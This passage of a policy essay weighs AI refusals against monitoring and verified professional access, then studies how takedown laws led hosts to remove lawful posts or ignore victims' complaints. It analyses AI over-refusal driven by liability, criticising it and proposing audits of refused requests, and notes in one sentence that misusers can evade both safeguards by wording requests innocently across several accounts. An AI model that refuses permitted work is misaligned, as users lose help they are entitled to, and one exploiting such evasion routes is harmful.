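A result above 1 means the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes. For refusal, with each legitimate answer worth 1, the result is (100 ÷ 999,900) × *H* × (90 ÷ 2) × 1, or about 0.0045*H*, which exceeds 1 when *H* is above about 222. For monitoring, where a mistake does 50 times as much harm as a lost answer, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 100. If *H* is 300, either safeguard is better than none, but monitoring is the better choice. If *H* is 50, the company should use neither.

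Now suppose monitoring also stops 90% of the harmful uses in time. Each safeguard then lets 10 harms through, so *H* cancels out of the comparison, and monitoring is better by about 15,000 however severe the harm is. Severity alone is therefore not a reason to prefer refusal. Refusal has to prevent more of the harm than monitoring would. It does with NCII, because the picture exists before any reviewer can look at the account. A company with good monitoring has a much better chance of acting in time when a plan takes three weeks.

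A company can also use both refusals and monitoring. If the costs of their mistakes with legitimate users simply add up, the total is about 25,000. The benefit depends on whether monitoring catches the 10 harmful requests that get past the refusals.

| What monitoring catches | Completed harms with both | When monitoring is worth adding to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 10 | 10 | Never |
| Half of the 10, as it would if the two safeguards failed independently | 5 | *H* above about 1,000 |
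| All 10 | 0 | *H* above about 500 |

In each row, monitoring alone stops 50 of the 100 harmful uses, so its overall success rate is a poor measure of what it adds to refusals. Both safeguards could easily miss the same people. For example, a careful user who words every request innocently and spreads the requests over several accounts may get past both. But monitoring can also catch misuse that refusals miss, because investigators can compare sessions that the model handles one at a time. To measure how much monitoring adds, a company should test it on requests that have already got past the refusals. A test on typical misuse would mostly measure how well monitoring catches people whom the model would have turned away anyway.

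### Verified access for professionals

The calculation gives every wrongly declined request the same weight, but a security engineer whose work depends on such requests loses far more than someone who asks out of curiosity. Companies can reduce this loss by checking who a user is and giving approved professionals a version of the model that refuses less. If half the wrongly declined requests in the example came from people who could pass such a check, the threshold for preferring refusal would fall from 375 to about 125, leaving aside the cost of the checks.

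OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of this kind in February. Its example of an ambiguous request is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair the code or to attack it. OpenAI later expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse a program without its source code. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May.

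Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can get Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well, since whether the model is safe enough depends on who is using it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on 6 October 2026, has three levels.

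| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

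Anthropic asks for more evidence as the danger increases. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must also show that the company has a security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

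The other safeguards still apply to approved users. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It normally requires users to let it retain their data, so it can monitor people whose requests it refuses less often, though some organisations are exempt. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. Anthropic also doesn't yet approve products that let a member's customers prompt the model directly. Otherwise, one approved company could pass its access to thousands of people whom Anthropic had never checked.

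In biology, OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, only to approved organisations. OpenAI limited it to American business customers in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff. Anthropic developed a similar programme for Mythos with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1.

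OpenAI also gives vetted biologists wider use of its ordinary models, on terms that make their employers do some of the monitoring. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone to watch for insider threats and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. That gives a university or drug company a financial reason to supervise its staff, which a ban on one scientist's account would not.

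Verified access is limited because an identity check can't establish what someone intends to do, and its requirements favour established organisations. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work before it can apply for Red Team Access. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. A student in Nairobi may have good reasons for asking a question but no institution to vouch for them.

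The method also doesn't suit every harm. It would do little about fraud, because there is no professional register of people who write emails. For NCII, checking the user's identity doesn't show whether the person in the picture agreed. An app for professional photographers could ask that person to confirm their consent, but it would also have to check that whoever confirms is the person in the photograph.

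## Overremoval: what takedown laws did to lawful speech

Someone who is defamed online, or who finds a fake nude of herself there, has to ask the host to remove the post. For about thirty years, legislators have threatened hosts with liability to make them act on such requests, which also gives hosts a reason to remove lawful posts. There is good evidence that they do so in response to copyright complaints, but the evidence for hate speech is much weaker than campaigners suggest.

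### What makes a host liable

Section 230 protects an American host from liability even if the host ignores a complaint about a post. The host is also free to remove lawful posts, and hosts remove plenty of them without a legal threat, such as spam and nudity, because users and advertisers dislike them. A liability law causes only the removals beyond these.

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. Instead, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbour, and *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) sets out its conditions. A host must remove material promptly after a valid notice, or once it learns of a specific infringement in some other way. It must not profit directly from infringement it can control, and it must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It doesn't have to search for infringement. The safe harbour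 is optional, and a host outside it isn't automatically liable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). But courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so staying outside is risky. Congress has since adopted a notice system for intimate images too, in the Take It Down Act of 2025.

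The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers all kinds of illegal content. A host loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly, and it usually finds out from a complaint. The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, keeps this rule but adds rights for people whose posts are removed.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 added deadlines and fines for large social networks. FOSTA, a 2018 American law, removed part of Section 230's immunity in sex trafficking cases and made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

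| Law | What exposes the host | What a poster can do about a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost nothing, even after a complaint | Nothing, unless the host offers an appeal |
| DMCA (US, 1998) | Ignoring a valid notice or known infringement | Send a counter-notice |
| E-Commerce Directive (EU, 2000) | Knowing of illegal content and leaving it up | Depends on national law |
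| NetzDG (Germany, 2017–2024) | Systematically missing deadlines: 24 hours for obviously unlawful posts, usually a week for others; fines of up to €50 million | Complain to the network, from 2021 |
| FOSTA (US, 2018) | Intending to promote or facilitate prostitution; some trafficking claims | Nothing |
| DSA (EU, 2022) | Knowing of illegal content and leaving it up; fines for ignoring users' rights | Get reasons, complain to the platform, then go to an independent body |

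### Why a host removes too much

Suppose a restaurant owner tells a European web host that a customer's review is defamatory. The host doesn't know what happened at the dinner, so it can't tell who is right. To use invented numbers, say the host sees a 5% chance that the review is unlawful, leaving up an unlawful review would cost it $5,000, and the review will earn it 10 cents in advertising.

Expected cost of leaving the review up: 0.05 × $5,000 = $250

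Cost of removing it: $0.10

The host removes the review, although it is 95% likely to be lawful. Hiring a lawyer to investigate would cost far more than the host will ever earn from the review. With these numbers, the host would keep the review only if the chance that it was unlawful were below 1 in 50,000. A short deadline makes wrongful removal more likely, because the host has less time to become confident that a post is lawful.

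The other parties to a takedown don't correct overremoval. Fiala and Husovec (2022) point out in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* that people who send notices seldom face consequences for bad ones, so they send too many. People whose material is removed could object, but few do.

A legislator could discourage wrongful removal by charging the host a fee whenever a customer appeals and wins. In the example, the host would prefer to keep the review only if the fee multiplied by the chance of an appeal exceeded about $263. If 44% of customers appealed, a fee of about $600 would be enough. If only 1% did, the fee would have to be about $26,000, so a right of appeal that few customers use would do little to change the host's behaviour.

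Some hosts have business reasons to resist removal requests. European law lets people ask search engines to drop outdated or irrelevant results about them, and Fiala and Husovec note that Google contests many of these requests, even in court. Gaps in the results make Google's product worse, whereas a review site loses much less by removing a single restaurant review.

### Copyright notices

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) conducted the largest study of the DMCA, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. With a team of law students, they also checked random samples from more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive of such notices, received over six months.

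Most of the requests in the main sample concerned Google's web search, and software appeared to have generated all of them. Nearly 30% were questionable. One request in 25 targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American exception that protects uses such as criticism and parody.

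A second sample, of takedown requests to Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses. In this sample, 70% of requests were questionable, but one person had sent 53% of all the requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share falls to about 37%.

A questionable notice may still be right. Fiala and Husovec report that Google removed 58.8% of the links in the image sample and left the rest up. If that percentage and the 70% describe the same requests, at least about 29% of the requests, a large share, were both questionable and successful.

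Both the DMCA, which gives hosts a reason to comply, and automation, which can repeat one sender's mistake a million times, contributed to these removals. Karaganis said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, though, that human senders were "even worse on average", and that the trouble with automation is that nobody can review so many notices. Some services had also gone beyond what the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. The services chose to do this, although legal pressure influenced them.

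Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* points out that the sampled notices came only from Lumen and mostly concerned Google, so the 30% doesn't describe all takedown requests. Google helped fund the research by Urban and her colleagues, who say the company had no influence on the methods or results.

The error rate varies greatly with who sends the notices. In a survey of the research for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to work on removals at Google, describes a study of removal requests for 9,890 Israeli web addresses. Two-thirds of the requests weren't about copyright, and most of those came from one abusive sender. Of the copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringement and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful.

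### Test notices

Researchers can avoid arguments about which notices are valid by posting something lawful themselves and then demanding its removal. In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom used ten internet providers to post a famous political text by Multatuli, a nineteenth-century author whose copyright had long expired. The page said the text was in the public domain. The group then complained under a false identity, and seven providers removed or blocked the text.

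Oxford researchers did the same with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one asked the sender for the formal statements the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent intermediaries increasingly unreasonable demands, and some removed even material he hadn't complained about.

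The providers in these experiments had been willing to carry the material before they received a legal complaint, so the threat of liability is the best explanation for the removals. The American provider's response suggests that even a modest formality can deter false complaints, though a comparison of two companies can't establish that. The samples were tiny, and the best-known test is more than twenty years old. Keller also warns that many researchers in this field are committed to protecting speech, and that there is less research on hosts that wrongly leave material up.

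### The dispute over NetzDG

The networks' first reports under NetzDG, for early 2018, don't fit critics' prediction that networks would delete anything doubtful to avoid a €50 million fine. Facebook received complaints about 1,704 posts under the law and removed 362. YouTube removed about 27% of roughly 215,000 reported items, and Twitter acted on about 11% of 265,000 complaints.

But those reports are a poor guide to the law's full effect. The networks usually checked a post against their own rules before checking it against German law, so a removal prompted by NetzDG could look like routine moderation. Facebook's complaint form was also hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

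The figures critics now cite come from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). For two weeks in the summer of 2023, researchers followed 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets and politicians. Software recorded the comments every eight or ten minutes to show which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 did. Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of the missing comments.

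| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Share of those that were legal | YouTube comments deleted | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

Nearly all of the deleted comments were legal. Some were spam, but on average more than 56% were ordinary opinions without insults or hate speech.

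The think tank suggests that fear of NetzDG's fines could explain why legal comments made up the highest share of deletions in Germany. Its Facebook figures don't fit that explanation well, because German pages lost about half the share of comments that French pages did. An earlier study of five media pages on Facebook in Denmark, which had no law like NetzDG, found that 6.2% of comments disappeared and that only 1.1% of those were illegal.

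The larger problem is that the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted a comment. NetzDG put pressure only on the platform, so a politician who deletes hostile comments is not responding to a threatened fine. The study therefore can't show whether the law, house rules or automated filters caused the deletions.

It also cannot support the think tank's suggestion that overremoval may be a bigger problem than underenforcement. To compare the two, the experts would have had to read a sample of the 1.2 million comments that stayed up. A filter may also have removed some comments within minutes, before the software recorded them, and those may have included more of the illegal ones.

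In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025), a researcher at the same think tank, blames short deadlines, vague laws and automated moderation for the removal of lawful speech. Each would make a host more likely to remove lawful posts, as the restaurant example shows, but the German data don't measure the size of this effect.

### FOSTA

Within days of Congress passing FOSTA in March 2018, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, saying it couldn't accept the new legal risk without endangering its other services. The section had also carried ordinary dating ads, but closing all of it was cheaper and safer than checking each one. Reddit banned several forums, including some for escorts.

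Legislators had mainly wanted to stop Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements. Federal agents seized it in April 2018 under older laws, a few days before the president signed FOSTA.

By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read the offence narrowly, as covering people who aid or abet prostitution. Craigslist may have faced less danger than it feared, but it had to decide how to respond five years before the court clarified the law. FOSTA worked mainly by frightening companies that were never charged, so a count of prosecutions would miss most of its effect.

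### Appeals that people don't use

The DMCA lets a user answer a notice with a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The host must then wait at least ten business days before restoring the material, and the copyright owner can block the restoration by suing. A parody of a candidate removed a week before an election would therefore stay down until after the vote, even if the counter-notice succeeded.

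Users seldom send counter-notices to contest removals. Fiala and Husovec report that the available figures are often below 1% of removals, far lower than any plausible rate of mistakes. The services that Urban and her colleagues interviewed called the procedure impractical.

Fear is part of the reason few people challenge wrongful takedowns. In a study Keller describes, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would react to a takedown, and only 34% said they would challenge one they believed was wrong. Women were less willing than men to do so. Another team followed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts and found they posted 3.2% less after receiving a takedown request.

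In a French government survey, 58% of users whose upload a platform had blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. The blocked uploads were mostly music or video. The survey relied on memory, and people who forgot a blocked upload probably didn't appeal, so the true appeal rate may be lower.

### An experiment with paid appeals

Fiala and Husovec tested whether a better way to appeal would change the result. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University and paired them as "hosts" and "creators", without telling them that the game was about online content. A host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, as half of them did, which stood for judging whether a post was unlawful. Wrongly removing a post carried no direct penalty for the host, but each post wrongly kept added ten percentage points to the host's risk of losing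 all earnings from that set of five rounds.

In the ordinary version, a creator could pay two tokens to complain to the host, which could ignore the complaint. Experienced hosts decided 42% of cases wrongly at first, and 72% of those mistakes were removals. Creators complained about only 12% of removals, a smaller share than when they started playing, because they had learned that complaining was pointless.

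In the other version, a creator whose complaint failed could pay five tokens to appeal to an outside body. If the creator won, the host had to restore the post and pay eight tokens in compensation. Creators now complained about 44% of removals. The share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. Creators earned more and hosts earned less, but their combined earnings didn't change significantly.

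Most of the improvement came from the appeals themselves. Hosts' first decisions became more accurate only on easy mazes, where accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. On difficult mazes it stayed at about 55%, because a penalty doesn't give hosts information they lack. The outside body in the game also never made a mistake, whereas a real one would sometimes restore unlawful posts, and no player represented the people such posts hurt.

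### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA adopted a version of this idea. A user can complain to the platform and then go to a certified independent body, usually free or for a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. The body's decisions aren't binding, although the draft that Fiala and Husovec discussed would have made them so.

The European Commission reported early in 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users appealed far more than they ever did under the DMCA, probably because they can complain with a few clicks and don't have to swear to anything or risk a lawsuit.

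The independent bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. Users choose which decisions to contest, and some bodies find for the user by default if the platform doesn't send them the post, so 52% isn't the platforms' overall error rate.

There are too few external appeals to have much effect on a platform's budget. Some appeal bodies also charge the platform whoever wins, which gives it a reason to avoid appeals but not specifically to avoid mistakes. The Act has helped many users get their posts back, but it is unknown whether it has made platforms' first decisions more accurate, because a platform can reverse 50 million decisions and keep making the same mistakes.

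### What Cox v. Sony changed

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court removed much of the pressure that copyright law had put on internet access providers. Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, which has about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

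The court unanimously threw out that verdict in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Seven of the nine justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, and that knowing particular customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use.

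Sony argued that this rule would make the safe harbour pointless, because providers would no longer face the liability it protects them from. The majority replied that the DMCA only creates defences and doesn't make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

That is probably true for companies like Cox, which only connect people to the internet. Ochoa explains that hosts differ because they store the material on their own servers, so a court may treat them as infringers themselves. A court can also hold them liable if they profit from infringement they could control. Neither kind of claim requires intent, and the safe harbour protects against both, so a host still has good reason to remove what a notice identifies.

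Lower courts have started to work out the limits of *Cox*. Six days after that ruling, a California court let a photographer proceed with his claim that Twitter had ignored more than 100 of his notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How courts are starting to apply Cox*, the judge reasoned that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. In June, however, another California court rejected an argument that refusing takedown requests made YouTube directly responsible for the videos, as *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026) notes. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, one copyright lawyer said she didn't expect "a material shift" in how platforms handle notices.

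The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to also make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. The ruling doesn't settle liability for defamation, fake nudes or violence, where other laws apply.

### From removed posts to refused answers

The calculation in the restaurant example applies to AI providers with little change. If a company can lose a lawsuit over a harmful answer but never over a refusal, it will refuse even when it is fairly sure that a request is innocent. A vague law would make this worse, as FOSTA did for online platforms, and the company might stop answering questions on a whole subject because that is cheaper than separating harmless requests from harmful ones.

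A developer's response to liability might also affect more people than a takedown does. When a host removes a post, everything else stays up, but a developer that loses a case over one answer will probably retrain its model or tighten a classifier, which changes the answers for everyone who asks something similar.

Unlike most hosts, AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid refusing lawful requests, since a refused customer may switch to a competitor. This protects common requests better than rare ones. A company would soon notice if its chatbot stopped helping with emails, but it could lose every virologist it serves without much effect on its income.

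Appeals work poorly for refusals. Unlike someone whose post was taken down, a user who was refused an answer has no finished work to defend, and a ruling a month later is little use to someone who needed help that day. Bans are closer to takedowns, because the user has lost something lasting and the company has a record that an outside body can examine. That body could review bans the company has upheld on appeal and charge the company a fee whenever the user wins.

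Refusals are also much harder to study. Urban and her colleagues could read notices in a public archive, and the researchers in Germany, France and Sweden could watch comments disappear. A refusal is recorded only in a private conversation and perhaps in the company's logs. Outsiders can send test prompts, as the free-speech audits did, much as Bits of Freedom sent its complaint about Multatuli. But test prompts don't reveal how often real users are refused or what they were asking for. If legislators make providers liable for harmful answers, they could also require providers to give independent auditors a random sample of refused requests, without the users' names. A fine based on the share of mistaken refusals in that sample would penalize over-refusal even if no user appealed.

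## Underenforcement: what takedown laws failed to remove

A false copyright complaint led seven of ten providers to take down Multatuli's text. Women who complained about fake nudes of themselves online often had much less success, because no federal law in the United States required hosts to act on such complaints until May 2026. Some victims used copyright law instead. Two studies led by University of Michigan researchers tested how well this works and found that results on X were very different from those on the rest of the web.

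### Two ways to report the same picture

For the test on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They checked with facial-recognition and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts then each posted all five pictures, for 50 posts in total.

The researchers posed as the women and reported half the posts through X's copyright form and half through its form for non-consensual nudity. In the copyright reports they claimed to own the photo, and in the nudity reports they claimed to be the person in it. In every report they added that the woman did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately. They then monitored the posts for three weeks.

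| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | X's own policy |
| Posts removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | None removed in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted the pictures | X temporarily suspended all five | X took no action |

X's policy prohibited sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate, permanent suspension of whoever first posted one. But X risked little by ignoring this policy, whereas it could lose the DMCA's safe harbour by ignoring a copyright notice. Li said in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that legal pressure works, unlike platform goodwill.

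Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, but the two kinds of report differed in other ways. The copyright form required a link to the original picture, which X could compare with the post. X allows pornography that everyone involved has agreed to share, and a nude picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The nudity form also asked for official identification, which the invented women in the pictures couldn't have. If X set the reports aside for that reason, a real victim with identification might have got the pictures removed, though X never replied that anything was missing.

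The 25 removals may also represent only about five decisions, because X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other. Five out of five against none out of five is still hard to attribute to chance. The posts averaged about eight views, and X might act faster on a picture that thousands of people have seen.

### Copyright notices across the web

The same group found much bleaker results beyond X. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images in Lumen, the public archive of removal requests. For about four weeks, software checked daily whether the pages listed in the notices still loaded. Only 4% of the pages had disappeared within 48 hours of the notice, and more than half were still up after 61 days.

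Google was faster at dropping the pages from its search results, but still took a median of 11.7 days. It had dropped nearly all of them by the end of the 61 days, which made the pictures harder to find but did not delete them.

Part of the difference from X comes from gaps in the study's data. Lumen receives notices mainly from large companies that choose to share them, such as Google, and the study didn't track notices that victims sent directly to hosts. Many people turn to Google only after a host has ignored them, so the sample probably has unusually many uncooperative hosts, and some had been ignoring the victim for longer than the study measured. Other hosts may never have received a notice. The 4% is therefore a good measure of how long the pictures stay available, but not of how hosts respond to a valid notice.

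The hosts also differ. X is a large American company that copyright owners can easily sue. The sites people reported most often for private images were small, and many sites that carry such images operate outside the United States, where a threat based on American copyright law has little effect.

However, 1,514 of the 1,564 notices concerned commercial material, typically pictures or videos that performers sell and somebody else had copied. The other 50 concerned private images, and about 39% of the addresses they listed were still up after 50 days. That figure is less reliable because the share still up fell from 95% to 64% in a single day, which suggests that one or two hosts removed a large batch.

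Copyright law serves victims poorly even when hosts obey it. The photographer, who may be the abuser, normally owns the copyright in a photograph, and a woman in a deepfake is unlikely to own the copyright in it. If a victim does send a notice, the person who posted the picture may receive her name and address.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images at the victim's request, whether or not the victim owns the copyright. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has enforced since 19 May 2026.

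The removal duty applies to services open to the public that mainly carry users' content, including social networks, messaging apps and video sites. According to an FTC warning letter, it also applies to any site that publishes non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The duty covers both real and AI-generated images.

A victim can request removal of a picture even if she doesn't own the copyright. A valid request must be in writing, signed by her or someone authorised to act for her, and include contact details and enough information to find the picture. It must also state briefly that she believes in good faith that the picture appeared without her consent, and include any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this.

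The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. The rule on copies matters because, in a pilot test, Li and colleagues found that X removed only the post they had reported, even when the same account had posted the same picture twice. The FTC has advised platforms to use hash-matching to keep removed pictures from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. But an edited picture can often get past the match, and the Act doesn't require one platform to look for copies on another.

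The FTC (2026) warns that a platform that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. It also suggests that platforms give every request a tracking number and send the victim updates. The researchers who reported nudity on X got no reply.

### The first months of enforcement

The week before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them.

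The FTC next sent letters to 12 "nudify" websites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC accused the unnamed sites of having no removal process. Such a process would do little for most victims. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network usually can't tell which tool produced it, and removing the tool's copy wouldn't remove the post.

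In September, the FTC again asked victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to complain if a platform had done nothing after 48 hours. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of any FTC penalty against a platform, or of how many pictures platforms have removed under the Act. Six months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of penalties doesn't show that the FTC has been lax. But with so little public information, nobody outside the companies and the FTC can tell whether pictures now come down faster.

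The authorities have moved sooner against individuals and websites. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the Act, reports the first domain seizures under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). Seizing a domain can cut off a site's usual address even if its server is abroad. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of federal prosecutions but says some of them raise serious questions.

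### False requests and the 48-hour limit

The Act makes removal requests easy to send, even for people who want a lawful picture taken down. The sender doesn't have to swear to the request under penalty of perjury, and the Act gives the person who posted the picture no counter-notice. It also protects platforms from claims when they remove a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Before the Act passed, civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would use it to suppress lawful speech. For example, an adult performer's former partner could falsely claim to act for her and have the pictures she sells taken down. Li, whose research supports the case for a law of this kind, also worries that fast mandatory removal will cause "collateral damage".

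The argument for a short deadline is that pictures spread quickly. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that online information often reaches most of its audience within about 30 hours, and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours, so a two-week investigation would spare the victim very little. The Act also covers a much narrower subject than copyright or defamation law. A moderator can reject a complaint about a restaurant review in seconds, but only if the platform has someone check it.

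This is a good reason to remove the picture before a full investigation, but not to deny the person who posted it an appeal afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest hiding a reported picture until someone has reviewed the claim. A genuine victim would lose little, because nobody could see the picture in the meantime, and the performer would get her work back. Congress could add such an appeal without changing the 48-hour limit.

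The copyright studies suggest that false requests will be common enough to matter. They can't show how common, because a false copyright notice can earn or save someone money and software can send thousands of them, whereas each request under the Act concerns an intimate picture of a particular person. Platforms could settle much of this argument by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they reject and why.

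### Meta's settlement over children

The Take It Down Act depends on individual complaints. Harm to children on social networks is different, because the victims may not know that anything is wrong and a service can have much better evidence than they do.

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over Facebook and Instagram (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger from the public. They also claimed it routinely collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of federal law. If true, this last claim is a clear case of underenforcement, because Instagram's own rules set a minimum age of 13.

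In a statement on the settlement, Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years. The settlement ended the trial after four days, and no court decided whether that was true. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had defended Meta's record in his testimony.

Meta agreed to cap children's daily time on its apps, stop notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably, and filter harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether several competitors adopt similar measures, according to *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Davy, 2026). That condition addresses the risk that a company limiting teenagers' screen time by itself will lose them to a rival.

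The $17 billion payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. The trial could have cost the company up to $1.4 trillion, according to *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026). Whether the payment is enough to deter Meta depends on how much the disputed features earned, which the settlement figures don't show. The delay also weakens any deterrent. Most of the states sued in 2023, so a child who was 12 then was about 15 when Meta agreed to change.

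The settlement has made it harder for Meta to argue that such measures are impractical. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to order similar changes, arguing that the settlement shows Meta can make them (Law360, *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). Two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to go further (Law360, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

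Meanwhile, technology companies are challenging state laws that impose many of the same measures. Their trade group NetChoice argues that age checks and limits on feeds would keep children from lawful material. A filter for posts about eating disorders could easily hide advice on recovery.

### Why hosts ignore complaints

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how a host might decide how to handle removal requests. Suppose 80% of the requests it receives under the Take It Down Act are valid. Deleting a picture without checking the request costs $1 in staff time and 10 cents in lost advertising. Checking the request properly costs $25. If the host ignores a valid request, the FTC fines it $53,088 with probability *q*.

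| What the host does | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.8 × *q* × $53,088, or about $42,470 × *q* |
| Deletes the picture without checking | $1.10 |
| Checks, then deletes if the request is valid | about $25.08 |

The host spends least by ignoring every request if *q* is below about 1 in 39,000, and by granting every request if *q* is higher. Checking requests is never the cheapest choice, however likely the fine is.

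X's behaviour in the test fits this pattern, since only the copyright reports could lead to damages under federal law. The Take It Down Act should give large American platforms a similar reason to act on reports of intimate images, because the FTC knows who they are and can collect a fine. A small host abroad may still treat *q* as close to zero.

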